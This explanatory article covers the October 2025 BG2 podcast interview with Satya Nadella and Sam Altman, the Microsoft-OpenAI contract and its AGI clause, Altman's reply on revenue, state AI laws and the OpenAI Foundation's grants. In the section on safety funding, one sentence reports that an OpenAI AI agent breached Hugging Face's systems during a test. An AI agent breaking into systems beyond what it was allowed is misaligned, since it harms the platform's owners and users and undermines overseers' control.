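# Satya Nadella and Sam Altman's joint interview on the BG2 podcast, October 2025

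## What was the interview, and what did it cover?

BG2, a podcast about technology and investing, released a joint interview with Satya Nadella and Sam Altman on 31 October 2025. Nadella runs Microsoft, and Altman runs OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. The investor Brad Gerstner, who hosts the podcast with the venture capitalist Bill Gurley, asked the questions alone. Three days before the release, Microsoft and OpenAI had announced new terms for their partnership, which began in 2019. Gerstner spent much of the first half hour asking what those terms meant and how OpenAI would pay for its plans.

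Gerstner had a financial stake in OpenAI because his investment firm, Altimeter, held shares in it. In the 74-minute episode, BG2's *All things AI w @altcap @sama & @satyanadella. A Halloween Special*, he described his side as "a buyer, not a seller" and told both guests that he admired them. He raised with Altman the doubt about OpenAI's spending that he had heard from investors all week, but he did not cross-examine either guest.

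### The partnership behind the conversation

Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, in 2019, was $1 billion. Nadella recalled having to ask his board to give the money to "this crazy structure", a research laboratory under a nonprofit, and said that Microsoft's founder, Bill Gates, was sceptical until he saw a demonstration of the model GPT-4. By October 2025 Microsoft had invested about $13.5 billion in total. Nadella said the money went into training OpenAI's models, which takes a great deal of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models.

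OpenAI's old structure had made it harder to raise more money. Nolan (2025) explained in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* that the for-profit arm needed to be able to issue ordinary shares, and that nearly a year of negotiation with Microsoft had delayed the change. On 28 October the arm became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. A public benefit corporation can sell shares like any other company, but its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group.

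The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have contested OpenAI's restructuring plan but chose not to. California's made that decision after winning promises on safety and the use of charitable assets. Several nonprofits, some former employees and Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now competes with it, had opposed the plan. Some critics feared that it would give investors and staff profits meant for a charitable purpose.

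Microsoft received roughly 27 percent of the new company, a stake that OpenAI (2025) valued at about $135 billion in the joint announcement. That is ten times what Microsoft had invested, and it implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion. Gerstner put the Foundation's stake at $130 billion, or about 26 percent, so the nonprofit controls the company although Microsoft owns slightly more of it. OpenAI also agreed to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute.

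OpenAI also pays Microsoft a percentage of its revenue. Neither guest gave the rate. Gerstner assumed 15 percent for the sake of argument, which would mean a payment of $3 billion on $20 billion of revenue, and Nadella confirmed only that the arrangement existed. How long the payments last depends in part on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The companies' contract had its own definition, which they did not publish.

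### The course of the conversation

Gerstner began with the terms of the deal (from 2:28) and OpenAI's nonprofit, then asked where OpenAI may sell its models. He turned to AGI and the revenue share at 8:58, and to revenue and compute at 11:38. There he asked how a company with a reported $13 billion in annual revenue could commit to spending $1.4 trillion, which prompted Altman's "enough". They spent about the next ten minutes on the compute shortage, future devices and a possible stock market listing. They then discussed regulation (24:31 in the episode's chapter list) and the outlook for 2026 (28:01). Altman left at about 31:50, and Nadella stayed for the remaining 42 minutes.

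Altman expected that in 2026 coding agents, programs that write software with little supervision, would move from tasks of several hours to tasks of several days. He also hoped AI would make "very small scientific discoveries" that year and larger ones in later years. In mathematics, AI exceeded this hope. By September 2026, AI systems had started to contribute new knowledge in parts of the subject, according to *Public Data for Health*, which Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) wrote for the OpenAI Foundation.

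After Altman left, Gerstner asked what Microsoft gained from OpenAI besides its shares. Nadella pointed to customers who had come to Azure from rival clouds, and to seven more years of royalty-free use of OpenAI's technology, which he likened to "having a frontier model for free". On business software, he argued that AI agents are taking over the layer of an application that holds its business rules. He thought firms that charge a lot for rarely used programs had a problem, whereas Microsoft 365 is cheap and constantly used, so it gathers the documents and messages that agents draw on. Gerstner then asked whether AI would create more jobs than it removed, and how many people Microsoft, with a headcount steady at around 225,000, would employ once its revenue had doubled. Nadella gave no number but said headcount would grow, with each person getting more done. He described a manager who could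 not hire enough staff to deal with some 400 fibre-optic operators and built agents to handle the maintenance instead, though this anecdote is not evidence about employment at large. When Gerstner predicted net job gains from AI, Nadella answered "A hundred percent" and pointed to the backlog of software work in any organisation, which he expected to sustain demand for software engineers. Finally, they discussed American industry, and Nadella credited data centres such as Microsoft's in Wisconsin with reviving local construction and supply chains.

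### Safety, and the Foundation's money

Safety came up early and briefly. The Foundation had announced that its first $25 billion would go to health and to AI resilience, meaning society's ability to cope with the harm and disruption that AI may cause. Gerstner asked why it had chosen those fields and how it would avoid the "political biases" he saw in other nonprofits. Altman answered only the first question. He said the best way to create value was to build good tools and let people use them, but that market forces do not serve people's interests in some areas, such as curing diseases and making the data widely available. On resilience, he expected that "some things may get a little strange" and that companies would not deal with all of it in the normal course of business. He said the Foundation could fund cyber defence, AI safety research and economic studies.

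That passage on resilience lasted about half a minute. Altman did not explain what strange things he meant or how OpenAI tests and controls its own models, and Gerstner went straight back to the contract.

The Foundation's giving started small, at about $41 million in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Nearly all of that was grants to 208 community organisations in December, which totalled $40.5 million according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. Little had gone to disease or resilience by then.

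Larger programmes followed in 2026. In March the Foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. The first $100 million for the life sciences came in April and was aimed initially at Alzheimer's disease. In September Mahajan and Trefethen announced more than $125 million for open health datasets. One grant pays for an attempt to obtain and publish the regulatory files of failed drugs, which companies usually keep private. Another, which ABC7's *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research* (2026) puts at $40 million, went to a cancer centre at the University of North Carolina for data that could improve personalised vaccines. Mahajan and Trefethen argued, much as Altman had on the podcast, that no single institution has enough reason to pay for data that everyone can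 use.

Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the resilience programme. In June 2026 Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, reported that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. He named four areas of work:

- defence against engineered pandemics
- cyber defence for organisations that cannot afford their own
- the safety of AI models
- the effects of AI on young people

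Economic studies have a separate programme, so every item on Altman's list is now covered. Zaremba also said that OpenAI's early team had thought a good outcome depended mainly on alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He now considers alignment one part of a larger task that also needs independent testing bodies and public infrastructure.

OpenAI itself separately pledged $1 billion for cyber defence in September 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) noted that one of the company's AI agents had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July. Also in September, the OpenAI Foundation appointed the safety researcher Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee that oversees safety across OpenAI, including the commercial company.

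Nadella had told Gerstner that the restructuring created one of the largest nonprofits, and the figures support his claim. The Foundation's interest in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, which made it the richest charity in the United States, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), which drew on a New York Times report. The same article said the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. Even if all the approved grants counted towards the $25 billion pledge, they would make up only 4 percent of it. The Foundation's fortune consists of OpenAI shares and rights to shares, so its ability to fund independent checks on AI companies depends on OpenAI's share price.

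### State laws or one federal rule

The speakers agreed most about regulation. American states had begun to pass AI laws, and Gerstner regretted that Congress had dropped a federal pre-emption clause, backed by Senator Ted Cruz, that would have overridden them. As an example of what happens without pre-emption, he cited Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which sought to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, or unfair treatment by automated systems, by placing duties on the companies involved. Gerstner thought the act would take full effect in February 2026 and create a "whole new class of litigants". He was wrong about both. Colorado had already delayed the start to June, and the act lets only the state's attorney general enforce it, so individuals can't sue under it.

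Altman said of OpenAI's compliance, "I literally don't know what we're supposed to do," but he named no provision that he found unclear. He called a patchwork of fifty state laws a big mistake. Nadella argued that Microsoft and OpenAI could handle differing laws more easily than a new company could, so rules meant to make AI safer would end up protecting the dominant firms. He wanted the federal government to deal with safety concerns, ideally in line with Europe, though he was not counting on that. Gerstner added that nobody was asking for no regulation at all.

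Senator Marsha Blackburn, whom Gerstner blamed for the loss of the clause, had argued in July that Congress should not stop states from protecting their citizens until it had passed its own protections, especially for children online and for privacy. Her objection was more about timing than the goal. Someone could want a single federal rule, as everyone on the podcast did, and still oppose the clause because it would have suspended state laws while no federal rule existed.

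States continued to regulate AI. In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a law that requires large AI developers to disclose risks and undergo independent audits, as reported in NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Law* (2026). Nadella's objection largely doesn't apply to that kind of law, because it leaves small companies alone, but it does apply to others. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compared the rules on automated decisions that California and Colorado will both bring into force on 1 January 2027. California exempts businesses below certain revenue and data thresholds, while Colorado has no exemption based on size. The states also differ on which decisions they cover. If a program ranks job applicants for a recruiter who examines the ranking, understands it and can overrule it, California's rules would not apply, because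 a human still decides. Colorado's rules would apply if the ranking had a real influence on the outcome. A startup selling that program in both states would have to work out these differences, which is the burden Nadella described.

The Colorado act that baffled Altman never took effect. The state repealed it on 14 May 2026 and replaced it with a narrower law, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). In October, Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reported that enforcement was on hold after Musk's company xAI sued. Federal pre-emption had got no further than a bill stuck in committee by June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026). New state obligations, including Connecticut's, were still coming into force that October.

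## What would a declaration of AGI have changed, and who would have judged it?

Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft would have lost its share of OpenAI's revenue, its exclusive rights and its access to OpenAI's research methods if a declaration of AGI had passed an outside check. It would have kept access to the models until 2032. Under earlier contracts, Microsoft could have lost access to the models too, and the AGI clause had become a source of tension between the companies.

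### The clause before October 2025

In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the blogger Willison (2026) traced the AGI clause to July 2019, when OpenAI announced Microsoft's first investment and wrote that it intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". Anything that counted as AGI would fall outside the licence. The early agreements gave Microsoft no rights after AGI, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026), a report from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

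The original definition of AGI became public when the 2019 contract became an exhibit in the same trial. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the definition, which follows OpenAI's charter almost word for word.

The charter's wording leaves a lot to judgement, and in 2023 the companies reportedly added a profit threshold. OpenAI would be considered to have achieved AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion, according to documents reported by The Information and cited by Willison. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* described the threshold as an addition to the charter's test, so a system would have had to meet both.

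Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI. Nolan wrote that Microsoft reportedly worried OpenAI would do so too early by pointing to one high-performing model. The profit test gave Microsoft limited protection because it required only the ability to earn $100 billion, which OpenAI could have argued from a forecast. By the summer of 2025, OpenAI executives believed they were close to declaring AGI, according to press reports summarised in Slashdot's *What is AGI?* Nadella had said in February that it was "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for a company to award itself the milestone.

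### What the new agreement changed

Under the October agreement, OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether it had reached AGI. An independent expert panel had to verify any declaration it made. OpenAI still decided when to declare AGI, though, and nothing in the published terms let Microsoft convene the panel itself.

| Microsoft's right | If the panel verified AGI | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
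| Licence to models and products | Continued through 2032, but no longer exclusive | Through 2032, exclusive through 2030 |
| Access to research methods | Ended | Through 2030 |
| Azure's exclusivity for OpenAI's API | Ended | Through 2030 |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Ended | Through 2030 |

Microsoft's main gain was its licence to OpenAI's models and products. The licence now covered models that OpenAI built after reaching AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", a phrase the companies did not explain. It excluded any consumer hardware that OpenAI might make.

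OpenAI defined research methods as the confidential techniques used to develop its models and systems, and counted models meant only for internal use among them. The definition excluded model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), architecture and the code for running models, so Microsoft kept its rights to those. On a plain reading, the distinction would have mattered most right after a breakthrough. If OpenAI had built AGI and used it only internally, Microsoft's rights to that system would have ended once the panel confirmed it was AGI, and would have returned only if OpenAI turned the system into a product.

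The companies said the revenue share would last until the panel verified AGI, "though payments will be made over a longer period of time". They did not say how much longer, or whether Microsoft would keep collecting money it had earned before the panel's decision.

A declaration would also have benefited Microsoft by lifting a restriction on its own work. The agreement let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners, but until OpenAI declared AGI, it limited the computing power Microsoft could use for models developed with OpenAI's technology for that purpose. The companies set the limits well above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time.

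### The terms as the speakers described them

Gerstner got two dates wrong. He told Altman that OpenAI could not offer its leading models on other big clouds until 2032, and he gave the same year for the end of the revenue share. Altman answered that OpenAI would keep "stateless APIs on Azure exclusively through 2030". Nobody corrected the date for the revenue share, and Nadella said only that it would run to AGI or "till the end of the term". On Microsoft's earnings call of 29 October, he had said that the revenue share and the exclusivity would last until AGI or through 2030, and that only the licence to models and products ran through 2032 (Microsoft, 2025).

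An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. With a stateless API, nothing is stored in the model between requests, so the customer's software has to store the history and send it again each time. Nadella explained later in the BG2 episode that this suited Azure because a company building an application on a stateless API also needs computing power, storage and a database to hold that history, all of which it can buy from Microsoft. OpenAI was free to put its other products on other clouds.

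Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) reports that the revenue share was 20 percent, not the 15 percent Gerstner had assumed, so the payment in his example would be $4 billion rather than $3 billion. Microsoft also paid OpenAI a share of its own revenue from OpenAI's technology, which nobody mentioned on the podcast.

### Calling in "the jury"

Gerstner described the panel as a jury that "you guys basically select" and that would have to decide fairly quickly. The companies had announced neither of those things, nor had they published the panel's size, its members, the evidence it would see or the test it would apply. Neither guest provided these details. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* objected to this secrecy and to the idea of a single threshold. OpenAI had written in March 2025 that the first AGI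 would be just one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, yet large sums in the contract depended on one event.

The complaint about secrecy is the stronger of the two. Contracts often set sharp thresholds for gradual change, and a threshold set by outsiders is easier to defend than one set by the company that profits from it. But the public has little reason to trust outsiders whom the two companies choose in private and who apply an unpublished test.

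Gerstner asked whether Nadella and Altman worried about having to call in the jury within two or three years. He reminded Nadella of having said on the earnings call that nobody was even close to AGI. Nadella had actually made a narrower claim, that he did not think AGI, "as defined, at least, by us in our contract", would be achieved anytime soon. An analyst had asked whether AGI or anything else could weaken Microsoft's position, and Nadella replied that AI would stay "jagged" for a long time, brilliant at some tasks and uneven across the rest. He argued that Microsoft's products would compensate for that unevenness, which made his answer both a forecast about the technology and a sales pitch for Copilot, Microsoft's family of AI assistants.

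Altman did not say when he expected AGI. He said it was good to have a process, that the technology would take "several surprising twists and turns" and that the companies would remain good partners. Nadella agreed about the process. Altman added that if OpenAI had superintelligence tomorrow, it would still want Microsoft's help in getting the product to people. Gerstner took this as dispelling some myths about the partnership. The remark settled very little, because OpenAI could want Microsoft's help and still prefer to stop paying it a fifth of its revenue.

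Neither man found the term very useful outside the contract. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August. Around the time of the deal, he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were aiming to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and they said they would define what that meant when they got there.

### Why Microsoft had less to fear

When Nadella spoke of having a frontier model "for free", he meant that Microsoft could take OpenAI's best models, train them further on its own data and build them into GitHub, Microsoft 365 and its consumer assistant. "Free" was an exaggeration, because Microsoft had invested billions to get this access, it paid for the computers that ran the models, and it still owed OpenAI a share of some revenue.

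His point about flexibility holds up better, and explains why he could sound so relaxed about the jury. Under the old terms, a declaration of AGI could have cut Microsoft off from the next generation of models while its rivals moved ahead, and every Copilot product would have suffered. Under the new terms, Microsoft would keep receiving models until 2032 whatever the panel decided. It stood to lose mostly income and exclusivity. Payments of $4 billion a year, as in Gerstner's example, were small compared with Microsoft's revenue of $77.7 billion in a single quarter. But OpenAI expected to grow quickly, so the amount at risk would have risen every year.

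### A test case from mathematics

Altman's hope that AI would make small scientific discoveries in 2026 shows how hard the panel's job could have been. He said of AI that can do science, "that is super intelligence in some sense", and two results from 2026 make a good test.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that the conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate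 solutions is NP-hard, so an efficient method almost certainly does not exist.

If OpenAI had declared AGI on the strength of those two results, a panel applying the charter's definition would easily have agreed that the systems outperformed humans at this kind of work. It would have had to ask how autonomous they were, and how much people had done to choose the problems and steer the search. The main obstacle would have been the phrase "most economically valuable work", because research mathematics is a tiny part of the economy, and a proof is no evidence that a system can run a payroll department or look after a patient. The panel would also have had to decide whether "most" refers to wages, hours or occupations, and whether manual work counts. It should have rejected a declaration based on the proofs alone. The proofs are a good example of what Nadella meant by jagged intelligence, and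 Altman's "in some sense" was a fair qualification, since expanding human knowledge in one field is different from doing most jobs.

Under the profit definition, the panel would have had to judge a business plan. A proof earns nothing by itself, so OpenAI would have had to argue that systems this capable could go on to generate $100 billion, perhaps by designing drugs or materials. The Decoder noted that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, so the panel would probably have rejected this claim too. But an AI shopping assistant with a billion customers might pass the profit test without being able to prove a new theorem or do most people's work. If the contract required both tests, as The Decoder reported, OpenAI could not have declared that assistant AGI, because it would not have met the charter's definition.

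It's also unclear whether the profit test still applied after the October 2025 restructuring. The test relied on the maximum profit that early investors could claim, and ordinary shares have no maximum. The companies did not publish the new agreement's definition of AGI.

No panel could have ruled on either proof under these terms, because the companies had already rewritten them in April.

### Amazon and the meaning of "stateless"

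Trouble over cloud computing led to the rewrite. In February 2026 OpenAI and Amazon signed a set of agreements. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and its cloud business, AWS, became the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies that build and manage AI agents. The deal centred on a system called the Stateful Runtime Environment.

Agents need memory in a way that simple chat software does not. An agent handling an insurance claim might read the file, wait two days for a manager's approval and then issue the payment, so some system has to record where it stopped. Under the Amazon deal, that record would sit on Amazon's cloud. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* explains that the difference also had a legal purpose, because Microsoft's exclusive right covered stateless APIs but not environments that keep an agent's memory.

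On 27 February, the day OpenAI announced the deal, the companies tried to head off a dispute with a joint statement (OpenAI, 2026). They said that any stateless call to an OpenAI model arising from the work with Amazon would run on Azure, and that Azure would continue to host Frontier. The insurance agent would therefore keep its memory on Amazon's cloud but send a request to Microsoft's each time it needed the model to reason about the claim. The companies also said that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it, remained the same.

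The argument continued in March, when the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action over whether OpenAI could offer Frontier through AWS. The partnership required customers to reach OpenAI's models through Azure, according to a Reuters summary in Claims Journal, *Microsoft Considers Legal Action Over $50B Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal* (2026). Reuters could not verify the report. An unnamed Microsoft insider told the Financial Times, "We know our contract, and we'll sue them if they breach it," as quoted by TechSpot.

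On the podcast, Altman credited Nadella with the term "stateless APIs" and called it a great phrase. The term worked well while customers mostly sent single requests to a model. Once they wanted agents with memory, the most valuable product lay on the boundary between what Microsoft had reserved and what OpenAI could sell elsewhere.

### The end of the clause

Microsoft did not sue. On 27 April 2026 the companies announced an amended agreement, published by OpenAI (2026), with these terms:

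- OpenAI may sell all its products on any cloud, though they will normally appear on Azure first.
- Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.
- Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of revenue.
- OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress".

The companies did not mention AGI in the announcement, but Willison and the technology journalist Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, both took the last phrase to mean that the clause no longer applied. They are clearly right about the revenue share and the exclusivity. But the announcement leaves out research methods, and Microsoft's access to those had also depended on the panel, so a declaration of AGI may still affect that access.

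OpenAI got much of what a verified declaration would have given it, without having to persuade anyone that it had built AGI. It could license its models to others and sell its API on any cloud. Microsoft lost its exclusivity more than four years before the 2030 date, but in exchange OpenAI gave up the chance to end its payments early, even if there was a scientific breakthrough. An analyst quoted by Foley thought Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI while working more with Anthropic, a rival developer.

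The cap may have mattered more to OpenAI than the clause did. According to a report in The Information cited by GeekWire, the cap is $38 billion, and The Information put OpenAI's saving from the new deal at $97 billion. If both figures cover the same years and the cap accounts for the whole saving, OpenAI would otherwise have paid about $135 billion. That is far more than Gerstner's example suggested, and it gives an idea of what a declaration of AGI could have been worth to OpenAI under the October terms.

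Microsoft and OpenAI do not appear to have changed their partnership again in July 2026. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported another revision on 28 July, but every term in the article matches the April terms.

The Musk trial that spring did little to settle what AGI means. The Information observed that the term came up constantly but hardly anyone discussed it directly. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers kept both sides from going into detail about AGI's risks because the case was about whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had sued too late, and the jury sided with the company within two hours, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

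## How did Altman answer the question about revenue, and why did the answer draw so much comment?

Altman said that OpenAI's revenue was well above $13 billion, offered to find a buyer for Gerstner's shares and said "enough". He then argued for about a minute that revenue would grow fast enough to justify the compute, but he gave no figures and did not explain how OpenAI would pay for the compute in the meantime. The answer drew so much comment because investors were already worried about how OpenAI would pay, and because Altman had snapped at a friendly shareholder.

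### The exchange

Gerstner first praised OpenAI as one of the fastest-growing companies in history, then compared its reported 2025 revenue of $13 billion with its $1.4 trillion of commitments "over the next four or five years". By his count, these included $500 billion to Nvidia, $300 billion to AMD and Oracle, and $250 billion to Azure. He said the biggest question he had heard all week was how the company could commit to so much.

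At 12:33, Altman replied that OpenAI was doing "well more revenue than that" and said, "if you want to sell your shares, I'll find you a buyer". He started another sentence, broke off and said "enough". He then said a lot of people would love to buy OpenAI shares, and Gerstner interjected that he was one of them. Altman added that some of the people voicing "breathless concern" about OpenAI's compute would be thrilled to buy shares too.

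Altman then said that revenue was growing steeply and that OpenAI was taking "a forward bet" that it would keep growing. He expected the growth to come from ChatGPT, from becoming "one of the important AI clouds", from consumer devices and from AI that can automate science. He said he rarely wanted OpenAI to be a public company, but the idea appealed to him when people wrote that it was about to go out of business. Those people could then short the stock, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less, and he would "love to see them get burned on that".

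Altman ended more soberly, saying that OpenAI planned carefully but "might screw it up." He also saw a risk in buying too little compute, because without it OpenAI could not build the models or earn the revenue.

Nadella backed Altman, saying OpenAI had beaten every business plan he had seen from it. He had seen plans that most commentators had not, but Microsoft was a major shareholder in OpenAI and one of its main suppliers. Beating plans when revenue was a few billion dollars is also weak evidence that OpenAI can meet a plan that needs hundreds of billions.

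Gerstner did not press the point. He quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that ten times the compute would bring in a lot more revenue, and Altman agreed that the increase might be close to tenfold. Nobody asked who would pay for the data centres before the revenue arrived.

### What the short versions left out

Most people saw a shortened version of the exchange. Tangermann's article, *Sam Altman Loses His Cool When Asked About OpenAI’s Minuscule Revenue*, included a 1 November post by the X account Compound248 that mocked Altman for getting "very defensive" and attacking nonexistent short sellers. Tangermann quoted Altman's offer to find a buyer, his "enough" and his remark about short sellers. He left out Altman's mention of new lines of business, his admission that OpenAI might fail and Nadella's defence.

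A week after the interview, the hosts of All-In, another technology and investing podcast, played a similarly cut excerpt in *Does OpenAI Need a Bailout?*. It kept Altman's retort, his claim of steep growth and his remark about short sellers, but left out every source of future revenue he named and his admission that "We might screw it up". Anyone who heard only that excerpt would have thought that he gave no reasons and admitted no risk. *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports* (Ma, 2025), published the day after the interview's release, had covered both.

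The missing parts of Altman's reply make him look less evasive, but they still don't answer the question. In the full reply, he talked about revenue but not about profit, loans, new shares or when payments would fall due. Ma noted that Microsoft's latest results implied OpenAI had lost about $12 billion in a single quarter, so a somewhat higher revenue figure would not have settled the matter.

The video also affected how people reacted to the answer. John Coogan, who hosts the daily technology talk show TBPN (2025) with Jordi Hays, first heard the episode as audio and thought the answer "totally reasonable". The video added body language, such as Gerstner stepping back from the microphone and Nadella laughing. Coogan compared it to the 1960 debate between John F. Kennedy and Richard Nixon, which is famous for leaving radio listeners and television viewers with different ideas of who had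 won.

The Deep Dive's *Altman Waves Off Critics On OpenAI’s $1.4T Spending Commitments* reported that Altman challenged sceptics to sell and "ended his appearance on the interview minutes after", which gave readers the impression that he had cut the interview short. But he stayed for another 19 minutes and talked about other subjects before saying that he unfortunately had to drop off.

He also returned to the risk of overbuilding. When Gerstner suggested there was almost no chance of excess compute in the next two or three years, Altman said, "There will come a glut for sure," though he couldn't say when. He warned that a very cheap new source of energy would leave a lot of people "extremely burned" by contracts they had already signed. He was franker about the danger here than in his reply about revenue, but these remarks attracted far less attention.

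### Evasion or a fair reply?

Hays called the answer "absolutely horrible". He did not think Gerstner had meant to be tough, and he thought people deserved more clarity because the market values of many other companies now depended on their deals with OpenAI. The promise of a hit device did not reassure him, since nobody else had made a very useful AI device. He argued that the plan would work only if advertising and shopping through ChatGPT became massive while subscriptions kept growing at the same rate. The only people he had seen defending the answer were Gerstner and a colleague at Altimeter.

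Several journalists agreed with Hays about the tone. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) wrote in Fortune's *Sam Altman sometimes wishes OpenAI were public* that Altman "quickly became defensive", and EnterpriseAM found him "combative rather than explanatory". The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says revenue is "well more" than $13 billion* called Gerstner's question entirely fair.

Coogan defended OpenAI, partly as a joke. He pointed out that its revenue had grown from $3.5 million in 2020 to more than $14 billion in 2025, and that growth had sped up in the last year. He and Hays agreed that revenue would reach the quadrillions if it tripled every year for a decade. More seriously, Coogan argued that OpenAI's losses need not worry its suppliers, because a company pays its cloud bills before it pays lenders or shareholders. But being paid first helps little if there isn't enough money. OpenAI was spending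 more than it earned, so its suppliers were relying on investors to make up the difference.

Altman's offer to find a buyer was therefore more relevant than it sounded. If investors are eager for OpenAI's shares, the company can sell new ones to pay for compute. One of the hosts of All-In similarly argued that OpenAI didn't need government loans when so many people wanted shares at 30 to 40 times its sales.

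The Deep Dive objected that answers about share buyers only increase concern when the question is how to fund $1.4 trillion. This is the better argument, because a buyer for Gerstner's shares would have paid Gerstner, not OpenAI. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that the sellers in a sale of OpenAI shares that October were current and former employees, so that money did not go to the company either. OpenAI could raise money by issuing new shares, but a company worth $500 billion cannot raise $1.4 trillion that way unless its value rises several times over. Strong demand for the shares showed that investors expected OpenAI to succeed, but Altman had said in August that investors as a whole were "overexcited about AI".

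### Gerstner's own account

In an X post quoted by The Decoder, Gerstner wrote that people were "reading too much into Sam being feisty" and that he and Altman had laughed about it afterwards. He told All-In's hosts that Altman had meant the remark as a joke, knowing that Gerstner wanted to buy more shares. He thought the exchange had spread because the question was "super important" and people were nervous about a bubble. But he was "a little disappointed" that Altman's feistiness had got in the way of the answer.

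Gerstner explained on the podcast why he had asked the question, just after Altman left. He told Nadella that his firm had spent 10,000 hours thinking about AI, but the rest of the world had not, and the plans looked overly ambitious to them.

On All-In, Gerstner gave the answer he thought Altman had in mind. He estimated that OpenAI's partners would bear about half of the $1.4 trillion, leaving OpenAI to pay $700 billion over five or six years, or perhaps $150 billion a year towards the end. He thought revenue might have reached a similar level by then, and that if it had not, OpenAI would renegotiate the deals to make the payments smaller or later. He also said that Altman had predicted revenue of more than $100 billion "multiple times" on BG2, which overstated what Altman had said. When Gerstner imagined OpenAI passing $100 billion in 2028 or 2029, Altman had interjected, "How about 27?"

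Gerstner is a good source on how the two men got on, and he published an exchange that he could easily have cut. His arithmetic calls for more caution, because he was an investor who wanted OpenAI to do well, and Altman had not confirmed that partners would pay half or that the contracts could be changed.

One of All-In's hosts greeted Gerstner by joking that he had crashed the stock market. Shares in Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Broadcom and CoreWeave had fallen 6 to 20 percent, according to the show. Chamath Palihapitiya, another host, called the fall and the interview "totally and completely uncorrelated". He attributed the drop to investors working out what AI spending would earn and taking profits before the end of the year. Nobody on the show offered evidence that Altman's answer had moved prices.

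### Friar and the "backstop"

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, added to the doubts on 5 November, when she told a Wall Street Journal event that OpenAI was looking for "an ecosystem of banks, private equity, maybe even governmental" help to finance its chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI walks back statement it wants a government 'backstop'*, she spoke of "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". When the interviewer, Sarah Krouse, asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, Friar replied, "Exactly." Such a guarantee would make loans cheaper and let a company borrow more against the same equipment, because taxpayers would repay the lender if the borrower couldn't.

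She corrected herself on LinkedIn that night, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its commitments. She said the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", which was that government and industry both had to play their part in building industrial capacity.

The remark brought politicians into the argument. *Sam Altman Agrees OpenAI Should Fail*, from Asianet Newsable, reported that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed any bailout of big technology companies. Julian Brigden, who runs a research firm, asked why OpenAI would need taxpayers to guarantee its debt if it was going to make hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI CFO's 'Government Backstop' Remark Sparks Online Fury*. Brigden had found the weak point in the case for a guarantee, since a company sure of Altman's forecast should be able to persuade private lenders without one.

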